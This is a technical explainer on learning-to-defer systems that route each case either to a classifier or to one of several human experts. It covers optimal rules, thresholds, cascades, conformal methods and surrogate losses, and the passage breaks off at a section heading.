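# Deferral policies that choose among several human experts

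## What a deferral policy decides when several experts are available

A deferral policy decides, for each incoming case, whether to use a machine-learning model's answer or have a person answer instead. Such policies suit organisations that have more cases than their staff can read and a model that does well on some cases and badly on others. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation on platforms such as Facebook, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. When only one person is available, the policy only has to decide when to call on that person, but when several are available, it must also choose which one.

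Suppose a clinic reads chest X-rays with three radiologists and a classifier, a model that gives each film one of a fixed set of labels. The films come in three kinds, and the illustrative figures below show each reader's chance of being right on each kind.

| Kind of film | Share of films | Classifier | Chest specialist | Paediatric radiologist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine adult | 60% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
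| Adult, faint nodule | 25% | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Infant | 15% | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| All films | 100% | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.866 | 0.872 |

A policy that leaves routine films to the classifier and sends all others to the chest specialist, the best reader overall, gets 92.3% of films right. Sending the infants' films to the paediatric radiologist instead raises the figure to 94.7%. Both policies defer the same films, so the whole gain comes from the choice of expert. The paediatric radiologist is the least accurate of the three radiologists over all films but should still get 15% of the work, while the generalist, who is more accurate overall, should get none. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023) rate the choice of expert as equal in importance to the choice to defer.

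Under deferral, the model decides some cases without human involvement and abstains on the others, handing those decisions to a person. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) contrasts this with decision support, where a person always decides and the system only selects what that person sees.

### Terms and training data

Let x be the model's input for a case, such as the pixels of the film, and let y be the correct label, one of K possibilities. An expert is a person to whom the system can send a case, such as a clinician, an annotator or a fraud analyst, though some studies use other models as experts. There are J experts, numbered 1 to J, and m_j is expert j's answer. The classifier h outputs a label h(x). The router r determines who answers. If r(x) = 0, the case stays with the classifier, and if r(x) = j, it goes to expert j. Learning to defer means training the router, alone or together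 with the classifier, on past cases that have both true labels and expert answers.

The optimal policy depends on two sets of probabilities. The class probability η_k(x) is the probability that label k is correct given x. Expert competence α_j(x) is the probability that expert j answers correctly on cases that look like x to the model. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation and stresses that class probabilities sum to one, because exactly one label is right, while competences need not. Three radiologists may each be right 95% of the time on the same kind of film, or all three may read it poorly.

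The classifier's confidence is its largest class probability. This equals its real chance of being right only when the class probabilities are exact, and a trained model only estimates them. Researchers are therefore interested in calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In an example from Verma and colleagues, if a system puts an expert's competence at 0.7 on some group of cases, the expert should be right on 70% of them. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Coverage and system accuracy describe the system as a whole. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier answers itself, which is 60% in the clinic above. System accuracy is the share of cases that whoever the router chose got right, which is 94.7% in the same clinic.

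Ideally, a training record holds x, y and all J experts' answers, m_1 to m_J. Comparing each expert's answers with the true labels gives an estimate of that expert's competence. This requires knowing which expert gave each answer, and many public datasets do not record that. Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues (2022), in *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams*, note that CIFAR-10H, a popular set of labelled photographs, provides only the distribution of human labels, and that labels from the Galaxy Zoo astronomy project cannot be traced to individuals. They instead used chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, which come with individual radiologists' readings and a reference label that radiologists settled by adjudication. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, had crowdworkers label posts for offensive language and recorded which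 anonymised worker gave each label. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that organisations often lack complete records and have just one expert's answer per case.

The notation α_j(x) and the theory below both assume that an expert's competence stays the same whatever the router does. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) disputes this for tasks where one class is rare. Learned policies tend to defer the rare class disproportionately, so the expert sees many items of the same class in a row, and that monotony can trigger cognitive biases and change the expert's accuracy. Where this happens, competences that a clinic measured before introducing the policy will be somewhat wrong afterwards.

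### The optimal rule

The zero-one loss charges 1 for a wrong final answer and 0 for a right one. For a classifier and J experts, the system's expected loss is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{r(x) = 0} · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + Σ_j 1{r(x) = j} · 1{m_j ≠ y} ]

where 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in braces holds and 0 if it does not, E averages over cases, and the sum runs over the J experts. The router picks exactly one party, so only one term is ever active for a given case. L is therefore one minus system accuracy.

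To minimise it, consider a single value of x. As long as the experts have unlimited time, the choice made at one x has no effect on the choices open at another, and the policy with the lowest loss overall is simply the one with the lowest expected loss at each x separately. If the classifier answers with label k, it errs with probability 1 − η_k(x). If expert j answers, the error probability is 1 − α_j(x). That gives K + J possible actions, each with its own conditional risk. The best label is the one with the largest class probability and the best expert is the one with the largest competence, which leaves one comparison:

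- if max_k η_k(x) ≥ max_j α_j(x), the classifier answers with its most probable label;
- otherwise the expert with the largest α_j(x) answers.

How ties are broken does not affect the error rate. Under this rule, system accuracy is the larger of the classifier's confidence and the best expert's competence on each case, averaged over all cases. It is at least as high as the accuracy of any team member working alone, and higher than every member's unless one member is at least as good as all the others on practically every case.

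The rule does not depend on how the experts' mistakes overlap. Only one person answers, so it does not matter whether two radiologists miss the same nodules. The overlap matters when several people read the same film.

The true η and α are unknown in practice, so training has to approximate them. Because L jumps between 0 and 1 on each case, gradient methods cannot minimise it directly and instead minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. The derivation also assumes that the classifier can represent any function of x. Mozannar and Sontag show with a small constructed example that a classifier of limited flexibility does better when training concentrates on the cases it will keep and neglects those the expert handles well.

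### How an expert can beat a perfect classifier

Even if the class probabilities are exact, so that no other function of x could predict y more accurately, a person could still do better by knowing something beyond x. An expert who knows only x chooses a label by habit or chance, and given x, that choice is independent of the true label. The expert's competence is then Σ_k P(m_j = k | x) · η_k(x). This is a weighted average of the class probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and the expert can at best match the accuracy of always predicting the most probable label.

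Real experts usually have information beyond x. Suppose that 60% of films that look like x come from patients with pneumonia. The perfect classifier, which has only the film, answers "pneumonia" and is right 60% of the time. The radiologist can also see whether the patient has a fever. Half of these patients do, and 95% of them have pneumonia, against 25% of those without a fever. If the radiologist answers "pneumonia" for patients with a fever and "no pneumonia" for the rest, they are right in 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 85% of cases. The router has no information about the fever either, but it needs only the radiologist's accuracy on films like this one, which is 85%.

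The earliest formulations of the problem include this extra information. In *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), the human decision-maker has data that the model lacks, for instance because a doctor can order more tests. Keswani and colleagues add that a model usually cannot imitate the experts' answers well, because nobody knows how much weight the experts give to the extra information, but it can still learn on which inputs they are likely to be right.

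More information does not guarantee a better answer. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should answer in these cases, despite its uncertainty. Conversely, an expert who sees only x may be more accurate than the classifier, because trained classifiers are never perfect. Hemmer and colleagues list limited model capacity, limited training data and missing side information among the reasons why individual experts outperform models in some areas. The policy should therefore compare α_j(x) with the classifier's actual chance of being right, rather than the confidence it reports.

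### Consultation prices

In the clinic above, consulting a reader cost nothing. A consultation price β_j expresses the expense of asking expert j in the same units as errors, so a price of 0.05 means that the clinic would accept five additional errors per hundred such cases to avoid the consultations. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds a known fee of this kind to each expert's prediction loss, though its experts are fixed prediction functions and so closer to models than to people. The optimal router picks the option with the lowest expected total. With zero-one loss, the total for expert j is 1 − α_j(x) + β_j, so the router finds the expert with the largest net value α_j(x) − β_j and compares that value with the classifier's confidence, which carries no fee.

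Suppose the classifier's confidence on a case is 0.82, and three experts are available.

| Who answers | Chance of being right | Price | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Expert 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Expert 2 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Expert 3 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The policy sends the case to expert 1. Without prices, it would have chosen expert 2, who is the most likely to be right. At these prices, expert 2 is a worse choice than even the classifier, because the additional 0.12 of accuracy costs 0.15. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states the general condition that an expert is worth asking when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. By that test, expert 1 would be worth asking up to a price of 0.08.

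Mozannar and Sontag let an expert's price depend on the case, so a scan that takes twice as long to read can have a higher price. The same arithmetic extends to buying information for the expert. In the version with advice, the router first finds the most economical source for each expert, counting "no advice" as a source, and then compares the experts, each with that source. An expert who ranks lower without advice can still be chosen if a source helps enough to cover its own fee and close the gap. A price makes a popular expert more expensive to choose but does not cap the number of cases, so on a busy day that expert may still receive more than the working hours allow.

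### Unequal error costs

Zero-one loss weights every mistake equally. In medicine, a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed disease, and in banking, a wrongly rejected applicant costs less than a fraudulent account. Alves and colleagues express this difference with a ratio λ, the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. In their main fraud-detection setting, λ is 0.057, so one missed fraud counts as much as about 17 false alarms.

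Accuracy is no longer enough to choose an expert. Let η_1(x) be the probability that a case like x is fraudulent, and let FPR_j(x) and FNR_j(x) be the rates at which expert j flags legitimate cases and passes fraudulent ones. With the cost of a missed fraud set to 1, the expected cost of sending the case to expert j is

λ · FPR_j(x) · (1 − η_1(x)) + FNR_j(x) · η_1(x)

Take an application with a 10% chance of being fraudulent, λ = 0.057, and three invented analysts.

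| Who answers | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.015 |
| Analyst B | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.900 | 0.058 |
| Analyst C | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.818 | 0.012 |
| Classifier, "legitimate" | – | – | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Classifier, "fraud" | – | – | 0.100 | 0.051 |

Analysts A and B are equally accurate, but B is almost four times as expensive. C is the cheapest choice, despite being the least accurate person on the team. The classifier's accuracy is 0.90, the same as A's and B's, so a router that chose by accuracy would leave the case to the classifier, which would pass the application as legitimate at about eight times C's expected cost.

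Experiments by Alves and colleagues show the same reversal on a larger scale, with nine simulated analysts reviewing fraud alerts. In the setting with the lower of two alert rates and λ = 0.057 (the weight of a false alarm relative to a missed fraud), the analysts raised false alarms on 25.0% of alerts and missed fraud on 1.9%, so they were right 73.1% of the time. Accepting every application would have been right 88.7% of the time, but its weighted error would have been about 3.4 times as high because it would have missed the 11.3% of alerts that were fraud.

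With more than two labels, each expert's two error rates become a table of how often that expert gives label m when the true label is k. The optimal rule keeps the same form, which Verma and colleagues derive for general losses. The system defers when every label the classifier could give has an expected loss at least as large as the best expert's, and it then chooses that expert. But the system must learn more about each expert, because missed frauds are rare and a false-negative rate takes many more records to estimate than overall accuracy does.

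### From the reject option to teams of experts

The idea that a classifier may decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow, who analysed it in 1957 and 1970. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it, Chow's rule is to abstain whenever the largest class probability is at most 1 − c, where c is the cost of abstaining. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) attributes the renewed interest in rejection to the spread of machine-learning applications. The rule is poorly suited to teamwork because c does not reflect who takes over. Madras and colleagues replaced the constant with the actual loss of the human decision-maker, called the result learning to defer, and proved that the older objective is the special case in which that loss is the same on every example. Mozannar and Sontag then gave the first consistent surrogate loss for one expert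 and any number of labels. Minimising a consistent loss yields the optimal rule, given unlimited data and an unrestricted model. Keswani and colleagues moved to several experts and let the system consult a committee. Hemmer and colleagues trained a classifier together with an allocation system that gives each case to a single team member. Verma and colleagues proved that the loss behind that allocation system is not consistent, and derived the first two multi-expert losses that are.

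## When a single uncertainty threshold is enough, and when it fails

The optimal rule compares the classifier's confidence with a threshold, max_j α_j(x), that varies from case to case. If the chest specialist reads films like x correctly 95% of the time, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is 0.95 or more. If nobody on the team reads such films well, 0.66 may be enough.

A simpler policy defers every case in which the model's confidence falls below a single threshold, such as 0.8. This is Chow's reject option, with the rejected cases going to people. Alves and colleagues describe it as the simplest deferral approach in the literature. Much of its appeal is that it requires no records of the experts' answers, but it needs another rule to choose the expert.

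### Conditions for a fixed threshold

Let p(x) be the classifier's confidence, and suppose it equals the probability that the classifier is correct. Let a(x) = max_j α_j(x) be the accuracy of the best expert available for x. A fixed threshold works best when a(x) is constant. If the best available expert is right 92% of the time on every kind of case, the threshold should be 0.92, or 0.87 if each consultation carries a penalty of 0.05.

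A fixed threshold also works if a(x) depends on the case only through the classifier's confidence and crosses it once. For example, people may find the classifier's hard cases hard too, though less so. Suppose that a(x) = 0.6 + 0.3 · p(x). The best expert is then right 75% of the time when confidence is 0.5, and 88.5% of the time when it is 0.95. The two are equal at a confidence of about 0.86, so the policy should defer every case below that. A single threshold fails if there is a second crossing. If a confidence below 0.4 usually meant a film so blurred that people do even worse than the classifier, the policy should defer only cases with confidence between 0.4 and 0.86. Any single threshold high enough to defer those cases would also send people the blurred films.

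More generally, one threshold is enough to decide whether to defer if every case that should go to a person has lower confidence than every case that should stay with the classifier. The expert's competence can vary across cases as long as this condition holds. Competence can also vary over time, so *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) replaces α(x) with α_t(x), the expert's competence at time t. The right threshold then changes even if the cases and the classifier stay the same.

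Choosing the reviewer is easy if all the reviewers are interchangeable, or if one of them is the best on every deferred case. That reviewer need not be the best on the cases the classifier keeps, since no reviewer sees those. If the best reviewer changes only with the classifier's confidence, p(x), several confidence thresholds are enough. Suppose that a junior reviewer is right with probability 0.60 + 0.35 · p(x), while a senior reviewer is right 93% of the time on every case but carries a penalty of 0.08, for a net value of 0.85. The classifier should then answer when its confidence is above 0.92, the junior reviewer when it is between 0.71 and 0.92, and the senior reviewer when it is below 0.71. Confidence thresholds fail when specialists' strengths depend on what the film shows, because two films with the same confidence may need different readers.

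### An example with four types of case

The invented team below fails these conditions. The classifier's confidence is exact, so it equals the classifier's accuracy on each type.

| Case type | Share | Classifier | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Reviewer 1 |
| B | 30% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.80 | Reviewer 2 |
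| C | 30% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Classifier |
| D | 10% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Classifier |

A threshold of 0.8 defers types A, B and D. The next table adds one improvement at a time.

| Policy | System accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 0.775 | – |
| Threshold 0.8, random reviewer | 0.814 | 0.039 |
| Threshold 0.8, reviewer 3 for all deferred cases | 0.830 | 0.016 |
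| Threshold 0.8, best reviewer for each case | 0.911 | 0.081 |
| Optimal rule | 0.916 | 0.005 |

Deferring to a random reviewer raises accuracy by 3.9 points. A random reviewer is right on 78% of type A cases and 77% of type B, compared with the classifier's 70%. This gain outweighs the loss on type D, where a random reviewer is right only 62% of the time. Sending all deferred cases to reviewer 3 adds another 1.6 points. Reviewer 3 is not the most accurate reviewer on either type A or type B, but is the best choice for a policy that cannot tell them apart. Matching the reviewer to the case adds 8.1 points, more than all the other steps combined. Leaving type D with the classifier adds the last half point, because the classifier is more accurate on those cases than even the best reviewer.

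No other threshold would recover that half point. The classifier has the same confidence on types A, B and D, so any threshold defers all three or none. A threshold above 0.95 would also defer type C, where the best readers are ten points worse than the classifier.

How the gain splits between these steps depends heavily on the reviewers' accuracy and the mix of cases. If all three reviewers were right on 85% of types A and B, a threshold with a random reviewer would reach 0.857 and the optimal rule 0.865, so almost all the gain would come from deferring at all. With the original reviewers, but with type D making up 40% of cases and A and B 15% each, deferring to a random reviewer lowers accuracy from 0.775 to 0.765, and the final step, keeping type D, is worth 2 points instead of half a point. If some reviewer were right on more than 70% of type D, the threshold would defer exactly the right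 cases and the final step would add nothing.

### Why better uncertainty estimates do not solve the problem

The threshold fails on type D even though the classifier's confidence is exact. Exact class probabilities describe how the true label varies among cases that look like x, but they contain no information about how well a particular person will read those cases. Two clinics could have identical patients and the same perfect classifier, with an experienced specialist at one and a trainee at the other. The optimal policies would differ even though the class probabilities are the same, so no formula based on class probabilities alone can be right for both.

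Class probabilities limit an expert's competence only when the expert knows nothing beyond x. Such an expert cannot beat a perfect classifier, so there is no reason to defer to them. An expert with additional information can have any competence between 0 and 1, whatever the class probabilities are.

In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about experts that are themselves models. They argue that class probabilities capture the ambiguity of the label, but that deferral should also depend on the expert's comparative advantage. One version of their method multiplies each label's probability by a factor that is larger when the expert does well on that label, then rescales the results to sum to one. An ambiguous case then ranks high for deferral only if the expert does well on the labels that are plausible for it.

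Bayesian methods have the same problem. A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Sampling from that distribution gives a range of predictions, and a wide range suggests that the training data did not settle the answer. This can improve the estimate of p(x), especially on unusual inputs, but the decision to defer also depends on how well the experts would do on the same input. The kind of uncertainty may hint at whether a person can help. A person often can if the classifier has seen too few examples of a rare disease, but often cannot if the film is blurred. Only records of people's answers can confirm this assumption. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states that, for systems built on language models, the optimal policy does not defer wherever the model is most uncertain.

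Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, come out in favour of uncertainty thresholds, and how they measured success matters a great deal. They used 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, an eye disease. They compared two trained deferral methods with thresholds on five uncertainty scores:

- the classifier's ordinary softmax output;
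- the disagreement within an ensemble of networks;
- a Bayesian neural network;
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and records how much the answer changes;
- SWAG, which estimates a distribution over the weights from the path that training took.

As the system deferred more images, accuracy on the rest rose with softmax, SWAG and the Bayesian network but fell with Monte Carlo dropout. With the two trained methods, accuracy rose at first and then fell, starting at a deferral rate of about 15% for one and about 40% for the other. One of the trained methods had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When the researchers added noise to the images, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still worked as intended.

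However, this study measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, only on the images that the system kept. It did not account for the skill of the people who would receive the others. In the four-type example, a threshold of 0.8 keeps only type C, and the classifier is right on 95% of what it keeps. The optimal rule also keeps type D, which lowers that figure to 88.8%. A test of this kind would rank the optimal rule below the threshold, although the optimal rule gets more cases right overall. The glaucoma results are therefore good evidence about which scores find the classifier's mistakes, but they don't show whether a given team would correct those mistakes.

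The same limitation applies to conformal prediction, which gives a list of plausible labels instead of a single answer. One could defer the cases with long lists. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller give a toy example of this in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022), deferring the hardest 15% of cases. The lists for the remaining cases become much shorter, but they point out that this approach ignores the expert's abilities.

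### Evidence from cascades of models

Engineers face the same decision when they chain models in a cascade. A small, fast model handles each input first, and a deferral rule determines whether to call a larger, slower one. A common rule is to call the larger model when the small model's confidence falls below a threshold. This rule ignores the larger model's mistakes, yet it often works remarkably well. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) examines why. All the experts in that study are models, not people.

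The optimal deferral rule for a cascade of two models is the same as for a single expert with a penalty for each consultation. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a confidence threshold performs as well as this rule at every deferral rate if the second model always improves more on the first where the first is less confident. This is true, for instance, if the second model is equally likely to err on every input, or never errs.

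The condition is stricter than the one for a single threshold, because it must hold however many cases the system can defer. In the example above, a threshold of 0.8 would defer exactly the right cases if type D were removed. But if the reviewers had time for only 30% of all cases, type A should go first, because the best reviewer gains 25 points on type A and only 22 on type B. Confidence is the same on both types, so it cannot rank them.

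Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which confidence is a poor guide, and they tested each on images. The one most relevant to teams of experts is when the second model is a specialist. They trained the first model on all the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the second, a larger network, on all the dog photographs and a varying share of the others. Taking the second model's confidence into account brought little benefit when it had trained on all the other photographs, but a large benefit when it had trained on only 4% or 2% of them. In those cases, with the ordinary threshold, it kept receiving pictures it could not recognise.

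A threshold can also waste deferrals when the data contains wrong labels. The researchers gave random labels to the training images of up to 25 of the 100 categories in the CIFAR-100 image collection. The first model had low confidence on those categories, so a threshold deferred them, but the second model could only guess too. Finally, a threshold can fail when the mix of cases changes after training. The researchers trained both models on data in which some categories had only a tenth as many images as others, then tested them on equal numbers. The larger model did better on the rare categories, but the first model's confidence did not show where deferring would help.

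Measuring the second model's confidence requires running it, which is the computation a cascade is meant to save. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small additional network to predict, from the first model's class probabilities alone, where the second model would do better. This network beat the plain threshold in all three situations, but it is not a safe replacement everywhere. If the second model's mistakes follow no predictable pattern, the network has nothing to learn, and its rule reduces to a confidence threshold. In one test, with a dog specialist that had been trained on 8% of the non-dog photographs, the network fitted its training data closely but failed on new images, even though its hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

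The same mathematics applies to deferring to people, with α_j(x) in place of the second model's chance of being right, and specialists are probably more common in a hospital than in a cascade. But the researchers could run the second model on thousands of images at little expense to find out where it fails, while a hospital has to pay for every reading. Their experiments also had only one model to defer to, so they did not test the choice between several specialists.

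In *System Switch* (2026), a fast language model passes its least confident decisions to a slower model that reasons first. In one pairing, passing on 30% of the decisions was enough to match the accuracy of the slower model alone. But when a well-trained fast model deferred to a weaker one, the combination never beat the fast model alone, at any deferral rate. Deferring by confidence still beat deferring at random, so a threshold can be good at selecting which decisions to defer even when deferring them is a mistake.

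### Choosing the reviewer by the labels still in doubt

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) presents a method that goes beyond a single threshold but does not train a router. It chooses the expert using a conformal prediction set, the list of labels that remain plausible, and works with any existing classifier.

The method builds the list using labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. For each case, it computes a score for how atypical the true label is under the classifier, for example one minus the probability the classifier gave that label. It then sets a cut-off so that a share 1 − ε of these scores fall below it. For a new case x, the list Γ(x) contains every label whose score is within the cut-off. The list contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, on average over cases, provided new cases resemble the earlier ones.

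If the list contains one label, the classifier answers. If it contains several, the case goes to the expert who has been best at telling those labels apart. For each expert j, the method takes past records in which both the true label y and the expert's answer m_j are in Γ(x), and computes

s_j = (records with m_j = y) / (all records with y and m_j both in Γ(x))

Bary and colleagues call this score segregativity. Suppose a skin lesion could be a melanoma or a benign mole. Reviewer 1 has seen 50 of each and correctly identified 45 melanomas and 40 moles, mistaking the rest for the other condition, for a score of 0.85. Reviewer 2 is more accurate over all skin diseases but got only 75 of these 100 right, so Reviewer 1 gets the case. If the experts tie, the system can choose the most accurate one overall or the least expensive. The list can also be empty. With one type of score, this means the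 case is very ambiguous, and the most accurate expert takes it. With the other types, it usually means the classifier is extremely confident, and the classifier answers.

The score can overrate an expert because it ignores answers outside the list Γ(x). As an extreme case, suppose that reviewer 3 recognised 30 of the 50 melanomas and 30 of the 50 moles, and gave all the others a third diagnosis that is not on the list. The formula drops those 40 errors, so reviewer 3 gets a perfect score of 1 and would be given the case, despite being right only 60% of the time on such lesions. The score makes more sense if the expert sees the list and has to choose from it.

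Bary and colleagues tested the method on two sets of images, with three classifiers each. CIFAR-10H contains labels from 2,571 people, who each labelled 200 everyday photographs and averaged about 95% accuracy. To train the competing routers, the researchers simulated expert answers for a further 50,000 photographs, based on the confusions in the human labels. HAM10000 contains 10,000 images of seven kinds of skin lesion. It has no individual human answers, so they simulated nine experts with accuracies from 14% to 80%. The ranges below cover the three classifiers. The trained router is the stronger version of Verma and colleagues' method, which starts from an already trained classifier.

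| | CIFAR-10H accuracy | Share deferred | HAM10000 accuracy | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 91.4–93.2% | 0 | 81.2–83.9% | 0 |
| Best single expert | 99.0% | 1.00 | 80.6% | 1.00 |
| Verma and colleagues | 99.6% | 1.00 | 89.2–90.2% | 0.07–0.15 |
| Bary and colleagues | 99.2–99.5% | 0.49–0.64 | 89.6–90.8% | 0.32–0.39 |

The two methods are about equally accurate. The differences on HAM10000 are mostly no larger than the variation between repeated runs. On CIFAR-10H, the trained router deferred every image, while the conformal method was a few tenths of a point less accurate but saved between a third and a half of the human work. On HAM10000, the conformal method needed more human work than the trained router, partly because the router's classifier had 50 additional rounds of training, which raised its own accuracy by about 4 to 5 points.

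The saving in expert labels is much clearer. The conformal method used 1,500 answers per expert on CIFAR-10H and 840 on HAM10000, while the trained router used 50,000 and 8,000. Bary and colleagues report a saving of up to 91.3%, based on their estimate that the weaker version of Verma and colleagues' router would need at least 17,196 answers per expert to beat the conformal method reliably on CIFAR-10H. The stronger version would need at least 11,407, a saving of about 87%.

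The method shares part of the threshold's problem, because the length of the list determines whether a case goes to a person, and that length depends only on the classifier. The researchers chose ε by testing system accuracy on 700 cases with expert answers, so the team's average skill does affect how much the system defers. But a case like type D, on which the classifier is unsure and every reviewer is worse, would still go to a reviewer. The method also assumes that an expert is equally good on all cases with the same true label. A trained router can learn finer patterns, such as a moderator's tendency to misjudge posts in a particular dialect.

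### The practical case for a threshold

An organisation can add a threshold to a classifier it already has and change the amount of human work by adjusting one number. In the glaucoma study, Wundram and Baumgartner had to train each learned method ten times with different cost settings to cover the range of deferral rates, and slight changes to those settings could shift the rate a lot. If a separate rule chooses the reviewer, people can join or leave the team without any change to the classifier.

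Researchers disagree about whether separate training is a drawback. Mozannar and Sontag accept that, with enough data and flexible models, estimating the classifier's confidence and the expert's competence separately and then comparing them gives the optimal rule. But they object that the classifier then cannot adapt to the expert's strengths and weaknesses. Alves and colleagues consider that adaptation dangerous, because a classifier that neglected the cases meant for experts will do badly on them when the experts are away. A hospital whose specialists go home at night therefore has good reason to prefer separate training. Mozannar and Sontag's objection carries more weight when the experts are always available and the classifier is small.

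Even a simple threshold needs suitable data to set it. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes a cascade in which a fast model evaluates each item and passes uncertain ones to a stronger model. On one benchmark, the researchers set the threshold on 78 items that happened to be easier than the rest. The cascade then passed on only 16% of the test items and was 17 points less accurate than the stronger model. Thresholds from other benchmarks did not work either, passing on anywhere from 33% to 100% of the items. The researchers conclude that setting the threshold requires a few hundred labelled items of the kind the system will handle in use.

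When a fixed threshold puts a case on the wrong side, expected accuracy on that case falls by the difference between the classifier's chance of being right and that of the reviewer who would answer if the case were deferred. In the four-type example, wrongly deferring a tenth of the cases loses 5 points on those cases. Losses from wrongly keeping cases are easier to overlook, because nobody reviews what the classifier keeps. If reviewer 1 were right on 99% of type C, a threshold of 0.8 would lose 4 points on 30% of the cases, or 1.2 points overall.

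An organisation with good estimates of competence can avoid both losses and still keep the two steps separate. It sets the threshold at the highest competence that anyone reaches on any kind of case, since the optimal rule would leave everything above that level with the classifier. For each case below the threshold, the system finds the best reviewer and defers only if that person's competence is higher than the classifier's confidence. In the example, the threshold would be 0.95, type D would return to the classifier, and system accuracy would be the full 0.916. With poor estimates, the comparison could leave the classifier with cases that a reviewer would have got right.

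## Losses that train the router

To compare an expert's competence with the classifier's confidence, a network has to learn to estimate both from past cases. In the most common design, the network gives each case K + J scores, one for each of the K labels and J experts. The classifier answers with the highest-scoring label unless an expert scores higher, in which case the case goes to the highest-scoring expert. Training should make the highest score belong to a correct option as often as possible.

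Gradient descent cannot train the router on the error rate itself, because it relies on computing how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Suppose the correct label scores 1.2 and an expert who is wrong scores 1.3. Raising the label's score to 1.25 is progress, but the expert still gets the case and the number of errors stays the same. That number drops only when the label's score passes 1.3, and then it drops by one. The error rate is therefore flat almost everywhere, and it has no gradient where it jumps. Mozannar and Sontag add that the system loss is not convex and is computationally hard to optimise.

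Training uses a surrogate loss, preferably a consistent one. If the model is unrestricted, then as a consistent loss approaches its minimum, the system's error rate also approaches its lowest possible value.

### The loss for one expert

Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more label. The network produces scores s_1 to s_K for the labels and s_{K+1} for the expert, and a softmax turns them into shares that sum to one, q_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_r exp(s_r). For a case with true label y and expert answer m, the loss is

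−log q_y − 1{m = y} · log q_{K+1}

The first term of the loss is the usual cross-entropy for training classifiers, except that deferring to the expert is an extra option alongside the labels, and the probabilities of all the options sum to one. This term falls as the probability of the true label rises. The second term applies only if the expert was right, and it falls as the probability of deferring rises. If the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, and raising the probability of the true label leaves less for deferring.

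The loss comes from cost-sensitive learning, in which each option has its own cost. Mozannar and Sontag weight −log q_i by the highest cost among the options minus the cost of option i. When an error has cost 1 and a correct answer has cost 0, every correct option gets weight 1 and every wrong option gets weight 0, which gives the formula above.

To prove consistency, they fix x and average over the possible labels and expert answers. With α(x) as the expert's competence, the average loss is

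−Σ_k η_k(x) · log q_k − α(x) · log q_{K+1}

This kind of sum is lowest when each share is proportional to its weight. The weights add up to 1 + α(x), so the best shares are η_k(x) / (1 + α(x)) for label k and α(x) / (1 + α(x)) for the expert. If the two labels have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and the expert is right 80% of the time, the shares are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, so the system defers. The denominator is the same for every option, so the option most likely to be right always gets the largest share, as the optimal rule requires.

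Mozannar and Sontag also tried a variant that multiplies the first term by a weight w whenever the expert was right. With w = 0, the network isn't trained to predict the labels of those cases. They ran 200 trials on simulated data with two groups of cases. The expert was good at one group, and the linear model was too simple to fit both. With w = 0, the system was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than one with a separately trained classifier and expert model. With w = 0.5 or 1, it only matched that baseline.

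However, a weight w below 1 breaks the consistency proof. Suppose the classifier would be right 90% of the time on some kind of case, and the expert 80% of the time whichever label is true. With w = 0, the best label counts only when the expert is wrong, so its weight falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The expert's weight is still 0.8, so the system defers to the expert even though the classifier is more accurate. A flexible network with plenty of data should use w = 1.

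### Two losses for several experts

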